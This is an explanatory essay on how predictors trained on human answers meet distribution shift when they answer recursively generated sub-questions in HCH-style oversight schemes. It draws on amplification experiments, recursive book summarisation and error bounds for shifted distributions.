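# Distribution shift when learned predictors of human answers are used on recursively generated sub-questions

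## What does it mean to answer a tree of sub-questions with a model of a person?

Training methods that rely on human judgement work less well when an AI system's output is too long or too difficult for a person to check. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to use AI to extend that judgement. Several of its methods use decomposition, because a person who cannot answer a hard question may still be able to split it into easier ones and combine the answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of recursive summarisation, in which a model summarises the parts of a long text and uses those summaries to summarise the whole, and warns that decomposition has failures of its own. In one experiment it describes, delegating sub-tasks helped with reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception, because the sub-tasks captured what a conversation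 was about and missed whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

Splitting also soon produces more questions than people can answer, by a wide margin, so designers train a model to predict what a person would say and let the model answer instead. The model learns from people's answers to a particular collection of questions, but splitting produces other questions, including odd ones that nobody would have thought to ask. Predicting answers well on the original collection doesn't guarantee predicting them well on the new questions. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between training and use distribution shift.

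### Humans consulting HCH

The ideal that these methods try to approximate is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", which comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first posted in 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult another imitated Hugh, who can consult another. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise specification available of a person's considered judgement, but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

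If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the process never stops and no copy of him answers anything. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, described a strategy that avoids this, in which Hugh answers whatever he can himself and splits anything too complicated into sub-questions for separate copies. The process then ends as long as the sub-questions keep getting simpler. If they don't, and question A depends on B while B depends on A, Hugh's way of answering no longer determines what HCH would say, because more than one set of answers fits the definition. In the comments, paulfchristiano agreed that he wouldn't count on a method finding a good set by itself.

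The size of the tree is the other obstacle. A commenter asked what HCH could do if each person had one day to think and could put ten questions to the next level, with ten levels in all. Christiano guessed that it might get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. With one person at the top, the tree would take about 1.1 billion person-days, or about three million years of human thought, to answer one question. Ought, a research organisation that studied this kind of delegation, therefore limits the size of the tree. In its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker has 15 minutes for a short task and may call on further workers up to a fixed total number of calls. HCH is the limiting case where the total has no bound.

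### Putting a predictor in the person's place

H is the person, treated as a function. Given a question x, H(x) is a probability distribution over answers, since a person may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Ĥ is the human predictor, a model trained on human answers, whose output Ĥ(x) is meant to be close to H(x). g(H) is any larger computation that calls H, possibly many times, and builds a result from the replies. If g splits questions and passes the parts down, then g(H) is HCH, cut off wherever the budget runs out, and g(Ĥ), with Ĥ in place of H, is the version that could actually be run. Even if Ĥ is accurate, g(Ĥ) may not be an accurate copy of g(H).

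Christiano's practical version uses a prediction algorithm P and defines HCHᴾ as "P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ". He distinguishes this from P's prediction of HCH, which would require P to forecast what an enormous ideal tree of people would conclude. HCHᴾ only requires P to forecast one person's response at a time, given sub-answers that P also supplied. This is easier to build, but Christiano expects the results to be worse in general. They can't exceed P's own abilities, and he guessed that they would fall short of them.

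In the scheme that Ought describes, each copy of the person is a worker with a small workspace that holds a question, the sub-questions asked so far and the answers received. A worker given "What is 351 × 5019?" may ask another sub-question, such as "What is 300 × 5019?", or send a final reply. Each sub-question goes to a new worker, who starts with only that question. So the input x to Ĥ often includes earlier sub-questions and their answers as well as the question, and the output may be another sub-question instead of a final reply.

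Language models already run trees of this shape. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), models break a task into sub-tasks and hand these to recursive calls. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formalises this process. Each call starts in a fresh frame containing only the sub-problem, solves it or makes further calls, and returns its answer to the parent's frame. A sub-call in these systems is wrong when it gets its part of the task wrong, whereas a node run by Ĥ is wrong when its answer differs from the person's, even if the person would have been mistaken.

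### The prime-counting tree

*Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Christiano's Arbital essay on training a predictor to imitate a person with as little human data as possible, gives a small example. A user asks how many 100-bit primes there are, meaning primes that take 100 binary digits to write. This question is the root of the decomposition tree, at depth 0. The person at the root asks two sub-questions at depth 1, how many of these primes start with 0 and how many start with 1. The answer to the first is zero, because a binary number written without leading zeros starts with 1, so that branch ends. Whoever gets the second question asks, at depth 2, how many start with 10 and how many start with 11.

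Each further level adds one bit to the prefix. Every node involves the same work of appending a 0 and then a 1 to the prefix, asking about both, and adding the two counts. The question six steps below the root, reached through the prefixes 1, 10, 100, 1001 and 10010, is how many 100-bit primes start with 100100.

The example allows a question for every string of up to 100 bits, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ questions, so nobody would run the whole tree. But it matters how the predictor would answer at any node that came up. Christiano asks what happens if it answers badly at node 100100 by giving an unreasonably large number.

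Roughly one in 69 numbers of this size is prime, so the right answer at 100100 is about 2.9 × 10²⁶, and the right answer at the root is about 9.2 × 10²⁷. Suppose Ĥ outputs 10³⁰ at 100100 and is correct everywhere else. The nodes above only add, so the total at the root is more than a hundred times too large. The error can reach the root even when nobody runs the lower part of the tree. A predictor that gets the root question directly has to predict what a person would say after hearing the sub-answers. According to the Arbital essay, if the predictor can predict its own bad answer at 100100, that answer affects its prediction at the root too.

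The collected questions are the ones people actually answered for training, and the tree questions are the ones Ĥ receives when a tree runs. For the prime counter, the collected questions might well stop at prefixes of three bits, while the tree questions go up to 100 bits.

### Learning to answer and learning to split

So far Ĥ has done everything a person would do at a node, but this work takes two skills, which a model can learn separately. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compare them to the base case and recursive step of a recursive algorithm. For the base case, people answer easy questions. For the recursive step, they demonstrate how to split a harder question and combine the results. In the paper's multiplication example, 384 × 19 splits into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and these split again until only single-digit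 products and multiplications by ten are left. A model learns the base case from facts like 5 × 6 = 30, and the recursive step from examples like 8 × 17 = 8 × 10 + 8 × 7. The paper notes that one model can learn both skills, because both turn one piece of text into another, but that separate models would also work.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) used one model to split questions and combine answers, and another to answer the sub-questions. In their method, iterated amplification, the first model, H′, is trained to imitate how a person splits and combines. It sends sub-questions to the second model, an agent X, and combines the answers into a reply. X then trains on these replies until it can directly answer questions that used to need splitting. They expected H′ to need far less human data than a model that solves whole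 tasks. Their experiments on toy algorithmic problems, which used a hand-coded program in place of the person, were consistent with this.

H′ can still fail when the rule for splitting questions is easy to learn, because it also has to read the sub-answers. In the prime-counting tree, the rule is the same at depth 60 as at depth 2, so a few examples from the top should be enough to learn it. But suppose the two questions below 100100 return 10³⁰ and 1.4 × 10²⁶. Only about 10²⁸ numbers, prime or not, start with 1001000, so a careful person would see that the first figure is impossible and refuse to use it. An H′ that learned from transcripts full of sensible sub-answers has no example of anyone refusing, and it may add the two figures.

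So both kinds of model share a weakness, because they learned from inputs that people actually dealt with but run on inputs that the tree generates. The definitions below use Ĥ but also hold for H′.

### What shifts in a distribution shift

Let C be the probability distribution of the collected questions and T the distribution of tree questions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) follows the usual practice of dividing distribution shift into two kinds. Covariate shift is a change in which questions come up. Here, C contains short prefixes and T mostly long ones. Concept shift is a change in how the person answers the same question. Someone working alone and in a hurry might estimate the number of primes starting with 101 differently than they would with helpers to count the two halves. In HCH proper, the same Hugh answers at every node under the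 same conditions, so the only shift is covariate shift. Real data collection can easily introduce concept shift too, through tired workers, changed instructions or a different group of people.

The division is not entirely clean. Chen and Xia show that the usual definition of concept shift fails when T includes questions outside the support of C (roughly, questions the collection could never have included). The conditional distribution of answers given a question is determined only where C assigns some probability. Elsewhere, one can set it to anything without contradicting an observation, so the measured concept shift can take any value too. This is a limit on what the collected answers can determine, since Hugh would still say something if somebody asked him about 100100.

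A scheme avoids this situation if it has coverage, meaning that every kind of question that arises in the tree also has reasonable probability among the collected questions. Christiano and colleagues state coverage as a condition for their method to succeed. In their experiments they could choose a question distribution that satisfied it, but they write that in more realistic settings the system designer would be responsible for constructing one.

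Chen and Xia propose a method for the case without coverage. They match each source question with nearby target questions, by moving one distribution onto the other in a way that keeps the total movement small, and then compare the answers across the matched pairs. This bounds the error under the new distribution if the predictor's output and the loss both change smoothly with their inputs. It isn't obvious how much that helps with questions in words. "How many 100-bit primes start with 100100?" and "How many 100-bit primes end with 100100?" differ by one word, but the second answer is zero because a number that ends in 0 is even. Their theory also allows measuring distance in a learned representation, which might place the two questions far apart. The bound would then depend on how good that representation is for questions that nobody has checked. They tested the method on enzyme data and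 image benchmarks, which are very different from question trees.

### Two measures of error

The total variation distance between two distributions over the same answers is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For a finite list of answers, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each answer. Suppose a person is asked whether 91 is prime and says "no" (the correct answer, since 91 = 7 × 13) with probability 0.9 and "yes" with probability 0.1, while Ĥ gives these answers probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no answer in common.

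Computing this distance requires knowing H(x), which a single reply from a person doesn't reveal, but log loss can be computed from the reply and the predictor's probabilities. It is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the person's actual answer, measured in bits. For Ĥ, the loss is −log₂ 0.7, or about 0.51 bits, if the person says "no" and 1.74 bits if the person says "yes". The average, weighted by how often the person gives each answer, is 0.64 bits. A predictor that gave the person's true probabilities would still average 0.47 bits, because the person is not fully predictable. The difference of 0.17 bits is the excess log loss of Ĥ over that reference. The Arbital essay uses a reference predictor that is good enough rather than perfect, and counts a predictor as acceptable for a day's questions if its expected loss on them is within one bit of the reference's.

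The average of either measure depends on which questions are included. Suppose Ĥ is at distance 0.01 from the person on short prefixes and 0.5 on long ones. If 99 percent of the collected questions have short prefixes, Ĥ's average distance on them is only about 0.015. But each full level of a binary tree has twice as many nodes as the level above, so most questions in a deep tree have long prefixes. If nine tenths of the tree questions do, Ĥ's average distance on the tree is about 0.45.

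## Why do sub-questions come to differ from the questions people answered?

The easiest questions to collect are the ones users bring to a system, and these are all root questions. A binary tree of depth 10, in which every question above the bottom level splits in two, has 2,047 nodes, of which 1,024 are leaves. For each question a user asks, Ĥ therefore handles 2,046 that no user asked. If people also answered every question down to depth 3, their answers would cover 15 of the 2,047 nodes, or less than 1 percent. Wider splits put an even larger share of the nodes at the bottom. If each question splits into ten, nine nodes in ten are leaves.

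These counts matter because splitting tends to make the questions at depth 10 different from the one at the root. Some of the difference comes from Ĥ's own output.

### Questions without their surroundings

People usually ask questions in a context they share with whoever answers, and sub-questions often lose that context. *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples "Which is earlier?" and "Which is longer?" from BREAK, a dataset in which annotators split complicated questions into simpler ones. These sub-questions make sense next to the dates or lengths that earlier steps returned, but hardly anyone would ask them without that context. According to Khot and colleagues, answering them requires special systems that can turn them into symbolic comparisons.

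Designers sometimes remove the context on purpose. Christiano and colleagues wanted iterated amplification to work on material too large for one person to read, such as a hundred-page design document. They proposed letting the person look at small parts as needed, and hoped that the splitting would end in questions about isolated facts. Other sub-questions get more abstract. In their example of comparing two transit systems, a question about total cost leads to one about trading off immediate costs against distant ones, and then to one about "our intrinsic time preferences". A collection of questions about buses and trains probably wouldn't include that last question.

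Missing context can also change the answer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise novels by first summarising short passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the local context and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A person with the same context might have made the same mistake, in which case the model would have predicted the person correctly and the error would have come from splitting up the book.

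A prediction problem arises when the people who supply the training answers know more than the model does, as happened in Wu and colleagues' project. To save time, people usually worked through the opening passages of a book one after another, so they had seen more of it than the model saw for the same task. This is concept shift, because the same written question can get a different answer from someone who has read more. Wu and colleagues didn't expect this arrangement to affect their results, but they later listed it among their mistakes, partly because it gave the people and the model different tasks.

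### The model's own answers as inputs

At any node above the leaves, the input includes sub-answers. Other people write these when people staff the tree, but Ĥ generates them when it runs the tree, so they may contain mistakes or phrasing that never occurs in the human transcripts.

An answer can also change which questions the system asks next. Khot and colleagues built a question-answering system and asked it how many children's books the writer of the sitcom *Maid Marian and her Merry Men* had written. The system first asked who the writer was, got "Tony Robinson", and then asked how many children's books Tony Robinson had written. If the first answer had been someone else in the credits, the system would have asked about that person's children's books instead, a question that a correct run would never have produced.

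More training doesn't automatically remove the shift. In Wu and colleagues' book project, each version of the model trained on inputs that a different version had written. Training changed what the new version wrote, so after every round, when it ran the whole tree, the nodes above the leaves received inputs from outside the earlier training data. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, following a 2020 paper by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike.

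### The 2018 experiments and the coverage condition

Inputs also move when the model that answers sub-questions is still learning. This was the situation in the iterated amplification experiments that Christiano and colleagues ran in 2018, in which H′ learned from the person H how to split questions and combine answers, while X learned to answer them. Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The system draws a question from a distribution D. H asks a sub-question, X answers it, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H gives a final answer. The system saves the transcript.
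2. H′ trains to predict what H did at each point in the saved transcripts.
3. The system draws more questions from D, and H′ answers them in H's place, with help from X.
4. X trains to give those answers directly.

At the start, X answers at random, so H gets incoherent replies and can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy these simple answers. It can then help H with slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn. Late in training, H therefore responds to very different sub-answers than it did early on, and an H′ trained only on early transcripts would have learned little about how to combine good sub-answers. The researchers therefore kept updating H′ throughout training. When generating answers for X to learn from, they also used an average of X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches, because early experiments suggested that this made training more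 stable.

The hand-coded program that stood in for H returned a question mark whenever the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, so its transcripts could include refusals. H′ therefore had a chance to learn the behaviour that it lacked in the prime-counting example. The five tasks were these:

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does element x end up after k applications of a permutation? | Apply it k/2 times, then k/2 times more | 7,000 |
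| Sequential assignments | What is the value of variable x, given a list of definitions? | Look up the definition of x and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing x? | Find a vertex on the way to a labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a directed graph? | Find the first vertex on the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
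| Wildcard search | What does a function sum to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

Wildcard search is a smaller version of the prime counter, with at most six blanks to fill. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used only the thousands of calls to H shown in the table.

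The method also needs D to cover the kinds of sub-questions that H and H′ ask, because they rely on X's answers and X trains only on questions drawn from D. If D leaves out some kind of sub-question, X never gets a training answer for it, and X's answers to that kind stay unreliable however long the loop runs.

The researchers met the condition in permutation powering, where the number of applications, k, runs from 2 to 63. If they had drawn k evenly from this range, 52 percent of the training questions would have had a k of 32 or more, and only 3 percent a k of 2 or 3. But a full tree that starts with a k of 32 or more has two questions with k from 16 to 31, four with k from 8 to 15, eight with k from 4 to 7, and sixteen with a k of 2 or 3. More than half of the tree's 31 questions would therefore be of a kind that made up only 3 percent of the training questions.

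Christiano and colleagues first drew the position of the leading digit of k in binary, so each of the five ranges gets a fifth of the questions. Halving k moves it down exactly one range, so the sub-questions are as common in D as the questions they come from. For wildcard search, they likewise drew the number of blanks first. For the other three tasks, drawing questions at random was enough.

This made the experiments a fair test of whether the loop could learn at all, but it left no gap to measure between collected questions and tree questions. Each task also had a fixed set of question forms and a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols, so no unforeseen kind of question could come up. Because H followed a program, the results provide no evidence on whether people can split real problems or whether a model can learn the messier ways people split them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this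 and expected realistic tasks to need many more calls to H.

Coverage is harder to arrange when people choose the sub-questions. For permutations, the splitting rule determines the sub-questions, but when people choose them, they depend on what each person decides to ask and on what X has just replied, so nobody can specify their distribution in advance. The designer could collect answers to the questions that come up in a running tree, but that has drawbacks too.

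### Summarising whole books

Wu and colleagues tried a recursive scheme for summarising books, a task with real people and real text. A fixed program cut each book into passages of around 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model from the GPT-3 family summarised each passage. The same model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. An average book produced about 200 passage summaries, 20 summaries at the next level, and only a few above that.

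People wrote summaries for the summariser to imitate and compared pairs of model-generated summaries. A reward model learned to predict their preferences from these comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly.

To keep the text flowing, each task also included earlier summaries from the same level. Auto-induced shift could therefore build up towards the end of the book as well as towards the root. Wu and colleagues thought it was worst higher in the tree, but they did not measure it systematically. The closest they came was observing that extra training on the leaves generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. The higher node's inputs then differed from those it had trained on, but they were better summaries, so a change in inputs can help.

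Because of the shift, Wu and colleagues trained the model from the bottom up. They started with the first leaves, which are the opening passages of each book, because higher summaries depend on these and people would have wasted their time judging summaries of bad summaries. Once the summaries of these passages looked reasonable, they moved on to the first subtree, which adds the single node that combines those leaves. In the last stage, they used nodes from the whole tree. They moved on from each stage when they judged the model good enough, without a fixed rule.

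The first subtree is only about a twentieth of the tree and contains nothing from the upper levels, but models trained on it did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. The main test used 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary of it and rated other summaries from 1 to 7. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and just over 15 percent scored a 5.

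The smaller training set was also enough on automatic tests. On BookSum, a set of books with reference summaries, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 43.19 after first-subtree training and 41.51 after full-tree training on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. Full-tree training scored slightly higher, 0.1821 against 0.1778, on BERTScore, which compares learned representations of the words. Wu and colleagues also gave the model's summaries to a separate question-answering model and tested it on questions about the stories. Using summaries from one level below the root, it scored 21.55 when the summarizing model had first-subtree training and 21.03 when it had full-tree training, on an overlap measure related to ROUGE-1.

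This is encouraging, but it's hard to say how much of it would carry over to a tree of human predictors. Every task in the book tree is a summary in the same format, and the program splits the tasks by a fixed procedure. The first-subtree models were also trained with reinforcement learning, which optimizes for high ratings instead of accurate prediction of what people would write. The purely imitative models are closer to Ĥ, but Wu and colleagues evaluated those only after training on the whole tree.

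The comparison is also unreliable, because the final 175-billion-parameter model from full-tree training was noticeably worse than the previous one. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation, and couldn't rule out a bug or chance variation between runs. The two kinds of training may have performed about equally well because the full-tree data was poor or badly used, not because there was nothing new to learn from the upper levels.

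*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* suggests that its full-tree results may have been disappointing partly because the input summaries got worse higher up the tree, and people agreed with each other less when they found the inputs less coherent. If this drift explains the results, the human data is noisiest at the nodes where good data would help the model most. People also judged each summary only against the text directly below it, not against the book, so a summary that faithfully repeated a lower-level mistake could still get a good rating.

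### When splitting makes a question more familiar

Splitting can also make a problem more familiar to a model, because a problem that looks new as a whole may consist of steps the model has seen many times. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond In-Distribution Success* by comparing training on questions and final answers alone with chain-of-thought training, in which a model learns to write out intermediate steps before its answer.

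One task was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. The models trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and were tested on lists of 10. Models trained on answers alone were 97 percent accurate at the training lengths and 14 percent accurate at the new length. Models trained with every step written out were 99.5 and 75 percent accurate. Another task was to count the paths to a position in steps of one, two or three, with some positions blocked. Accuracy fell from 83 to 21 percent with answers alone, and from 100 to 81 percent with the steps.

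The lists of 10 are unfamiliar as whole problems, but adding one more number and updating the count is the same operation at any length. More data did not make up for the lack of steps, since even with 10 million training examples the answer-only models reached only about 30 percent on the new lengths.

The paper also reports two versions of a task in which a model recovers equations from examples and then uses them. Under shift, the answer-only models got 2 and 13 percent right, and the step-by-step models got 96 and 91 percent. The answer-only models got only 39 and 49 percent right even on the kind of problem they trained on, although the abstract describes answer-only models as near-perfect before the shift. The apparently larger benefit of working step by step therefore partly reflects the answer-only models' failure to learn the task, so the two sequence tasks are better evidence about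 shift.

Two further results suggest that the benefit can disappear when steps are missing or don't repeat the conditions they depend on. Training with only 30 to 50 percent of the steps made performance under shift worse. In the equation task, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy under shift was 95 percent in both versions when each step repeated its conditions. Without the repetition, accuracy fell to 13 and 56 percent, and the models also did much worse on their training problems. The dance invitation in *Pride and Prejudice* went wrong for a similar reason, because the passage came without the information needed to interpret it.

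These were synthetic tasks whose correct steps a program could generate, and a single model wrote all the steps in one continuous text. A tree adds a difficulty because somebody has to phrase each sub-question for a separate call.

Khot and colleagues trained the splitter to write questions in the language of the model that would answer them. They first trained a generator on SQuAD, a large set of factual questions about short texts, to write questions in the same style. They used this generator to produce possible sub-questions for harder problems and kept those that the answering model got right. They then trained a next-question generator on these examples.

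One problem asks how many years the services sector took to rebound. The system asks in what year it rebounded (2003), then when it started to take a dip (2002), and passes both years to a calculator. The phrase "start to take a dip" isn't in the original question, so splitting that question into pieces could not have produced it. On DROP, a set of questions that need arithmetic, the system scored 3.7 points below a leading specialised model, but 2 points above it when training data was limited.

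The method makes the questions in the tree more like the collected questions, so the answering model has to generalize less. But it chooses sub-questions because a particular model can answer them, whereas in HCH the person decides what to ask. If Hugh would have asked a question that is hard for the model and the system asks an easier one instead, the tree as a whole may no longer imitate Hugh, even if every individual prediction is accurate.

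### Models trained to call themselves

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* measures how recursion behaves under distribution shift. Its test problems are nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), evaluated modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit. In this example, double(2) is 4, squaring gives 16, which reduces to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model learned to write the whole calculation as a single long text, while the other solved each sub-expression in its own recursive call.

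Both models trained on calculations of up to 595 tokens and were nearly perfect on new ones within that limit. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times the limit, the recursive model still got 99.6 percent right, while the single-text model got 14.2 percent, little better than guessing a digit. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* attributes the difference to shortcuts. A model that reads the full text can learn to copy a nearby value that happened to match the answer in training. The recursive model can't learn to do this because it sees only the sub-problem.

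According to the accompanying theory, this is guaranteed to work when the model answered the sub-problem correctly in training and sees only the sub-problem. It will then answer correctly again at any depth and under any parent, because its input has not changed. The guarantee does not extend to new sub-problems. In the experiment, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4 percent on calculations more than five times the training limit, where some individual sub-problems were also longer than any in training.

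Depth alone therefore doesn't make Ĥ less safe on a sub-question that people have already answered, whether it appears at depth 2 or depth 60, provided the input is identical. But the inputs at combining nodes include sub-answers, so a familiar question can appear with figures that never accompanied it in Ĥ's training data. The theory also assumes that the right answer depends only on the text of the sub-problem, which is true for arithmetic but often not for passages from novels.

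Work with larger models has mostly not measured this difference. *Recursive Language Models* describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 example runs, but only in the role of the root, on the reasoning that answering sub-calls well takes roughly the same skill as general reasoning. This assumes that sub-calls are similar enough to ordinary requests, which distribution shift puts in doubt. The assumption may be safe when a sub-call contains a piece of a long document and a plain instruction.

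Scores at different recursion depths measure performance on whole tasks, so they don't distinguish a model that received strange inputs from one that made ordinary mistakes more often. With GPT-5 at the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls below it, scores on a test that involves comparing pairs of entries rose from 58 at depth one to 76 at depth three. On questions about large code repositories, the same system's score peaked at 66 at depth two and fell to 58 at depth three. Qwen3-Coder got worse at the code questions with each added level, but much better at a research task. *Recursive Language Models* attributes Qwen3-Coder's lower average at greater depths to syntax errors that carry over into sub-calls.

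*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* formally defines this kind of computation. Under its definition, a formatting error can do more than lower a score, because the entire run has no result if any call it depends on produces text in the wrong format.

Some training methods build in a mismatch between training and use. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes training a model to solve one task in a chain and hand the next to a copy of itself. A teacher model produced 2,809 example calls, of which 2,479 went into the training data. A program answers the sub-calls in these examples, so the model learns to delegate without reading anything that a real copy of it wrote. The data does include 202 examples of stopping correctly after two failed attempts.

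None of these recursive models was predicting what a person would say, so they can't show how often Ĥ would meet an unfamiliar question. They do suggest looking at the questions where the splitting ends. 384 × 19 breaks down into multiplications by ten and single-digit products, and people can answer every single-digit product because there are only 100. The prime counter's branches end in questions about whether a particular 100-bit number is prime, and there are about 6.3 × 10²⁹ of those, far too many for people to answer them all.

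## How wrong can the predictor be on one unfamiliar sub-question?

Ĥ can be completely wrong on a single question that nobody has answered, with its answers at distance 1 from the person's. Good answers to other questions don't rule this out unless something connects those questions to this one. Without such a connection, the collected answers can only limit Ĥ's average error over many tree questions, and even that requires coverage.

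### The probability-ratio bound

Let e(x) be Ĥ's error on question x, from 0 to 1. This could be the total variation distance from the person's answers, or just 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E(C), the error on collected questions, is the average of e(x) weighted by C(x). E(T), the error on tree questions, is the average weighted by T(x). Wherever C(x) is above zero,

T(x)e(x) = (T(x) / C(x)) × C(x)e(x).

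Let W be the largest value of T(x)/C(x). Putting W in place of every ratio and adding up over all questions gives

E(T) ≤ W × E(C).

If no question is more than twice as likely in the tree as in the collection, the error at most doubles. This holds for any model, as long as the person answers a question the same way in both places. In the permutation task from the 2018 amplification experiments, drawing the exponent k evenly would have made W, the largest ratio between the two likelihoods, about 16 for a full tree. The experiments instead drew the position of k's leading digit first, which reduced W to about 2.6.

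Now suppose that Ĥ errs on 1 percent of the collected questions, and that one kind of question makes up 0.1 percent of these but 20 percent of the tree. W is 200, so the bound is 200 percent, which is uninformative. We can calculate the tree error directly instead. If Ĥ is wrong on every question of the rare kind, those mistakes are a tenth of its errors on the collection, and its error rate on everything else is about 0.9 percent. Its error in the tree is then 0.2 × 100 percent plus 0.8 × 0.9 percent, or about 20.7 percent. If Ĥ instead gets every question of the rare kind right, but still scores 99 percent on the collected questions, its tree error is about 0.8 percent.

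Adding more questions from the same collection improves the test only slowly. A test set of 1,000 questions contains one of the rare kind on average, and more than a third of such sets contain none. To guarantee a tree error of at most 5 percent through W, Ĥ could make at most one mistake per 4,000 collected questions. Confirming this with 95 percent confidence would take about 12,000 human answers with no mismatches.

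The usual remedy is to weight each collected answer by T(x)/C(x) in training, so that the collection resembles the tree. With 10,000 collected answers, the roughly ten of the rare kind would carry a fifth of the total weight. By a standard rule of thumb for weighted samples, the 10,000 answers are about as informative as 250 unweighted ones. According to *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), a predictor trained with these weights can still learn at the best possible rate when the ratio has no maximum, if the ratio is known and the average of its square is finite. In practice, designers have to estimate the ratio, and the corrected results can depend heavily on how they do it.

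### Where the collection has no probability

If C(x) is zero, the first step of the derivation divides by zero and there is no bound. Suppose the collected questions about primes stop at prefixes of three bits. A predictor that is right on all of these and wrong on every longer prefix has E(C) = 0, while E(T) is close to 1 for a full tree. Weighting can't help, because there are no answers for the longer prefixes to give more weight to. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this lack of coverage as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

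Coverage doesn't require anyone to answer every question. If the designer picks a prefix length uniformly from 1 to 100 and then a random prefix of that length, 1 percent of the collected questions have 100 bits, compared with half of the questions in a full tree. W is therefore about 50, even though the collection leaves out almost every question in the tree. An error of 0.1 percent on the collected questions then guarantees an error of at most 5 percent on the tree.

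That works because prefixes are easy to list and sample. Nobody can write down C(x) for questions in ordinary language, so in practice we have to sort questions into kinds and compare how common each kind is. This also assumes that Ĥ's error rate within a kind is the same in the collection as in the tree. That assumption might fail if, for example, "questions about costs" made up 5 percent of both but were much stranger at depth 10 of the tree.

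### Adding the shift instead of multiplying by it

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a different kind of bound for questions with two possible answers. Let F be the class of predictors that training could produce. Leaving out a term for sampling error,

E(T) ≤ E(C) + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in F, between how often the pair disagrees on the collection and how often it disagrees on the tree. It is half of what the paper calls the HΔH-divergence. λ is the smallest value of E(C) + E(T) that any one predictor in F achieves, and the predictor that achieves it is the best joint predictor.

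The bound follows from combining three inequalities. On the tree, Ĥ's error is at most the best joint predictor's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most D higher on the tree than on the collected questions. On the collected questions, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors.

In the example with the rare kind, two predictors that differ only on that kind disagree on 0.1 percent of collected questions and 20 percent of tree questions. No other pair's disagreement rate changes by more, so D is at most 19.9 points and the bound is at most 20.9 percent plus λ. This is very close to the true worst case, whereas the ratio bound gave no information. But D doesn't shrink as Ĥ improves. If Ĥ's error on collected questions fell to 0.01 percent, the ratio bound would be 2 percent, while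 the bound using D would still be about 20 percent.

For human answers, E(C) is how often Ĥ differs from the person on the kind of question that people answered, and it can be measured directly on held-out answers. The designer can estimate D from the questions alone by running the tree, saving its questions, and training a classifier to tell them apart from the collected ones. The better the classifier does, the larger D is. In the prime-counting tree, a classifier that checks whether a prefix is longer than three bits is always right, so if F is flexible enough to include predictors that differ only on long prefixes, D is 1 and the bound rules out no error rate. D would probably be uninformative for a language model too, because F would be flexible enough to separate almost any two collections of questions.

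The formula above leaves out a sampling term, which is also large. This term depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of questions on which F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For a VC dimension of 1,000, it adds about 68 points even with a million questions from each side.

### The term that needs human answers

λ is small if a single predictor in F can match the person on both sorts of question. A person's answers deep in the tree therefore have to fit together with their ordinary answers closely enough for one model to reproduce both. λ also grows when people are inconsistent. If a person gives their less usual answer 10 percent of the time, even the best fixed yes-or-no predictor errs 10 percent of the time on each side. That makes λ 20 percent and the whole bound at least 30 percent, even if nothing has shifted.

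Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the E(C) term if, on the collected questions, the predictor disagrees with each member of F at most a small ε more often than the person does. The bound is then λ plus a discrepancy term plus ε, about 20 percent in this example. A predictor that reproduces the person's 90–10 split meets the condition. It disagrees with a fresh reply 18 percent of the time, which is how often the person would disagree with themselves if asked twice.

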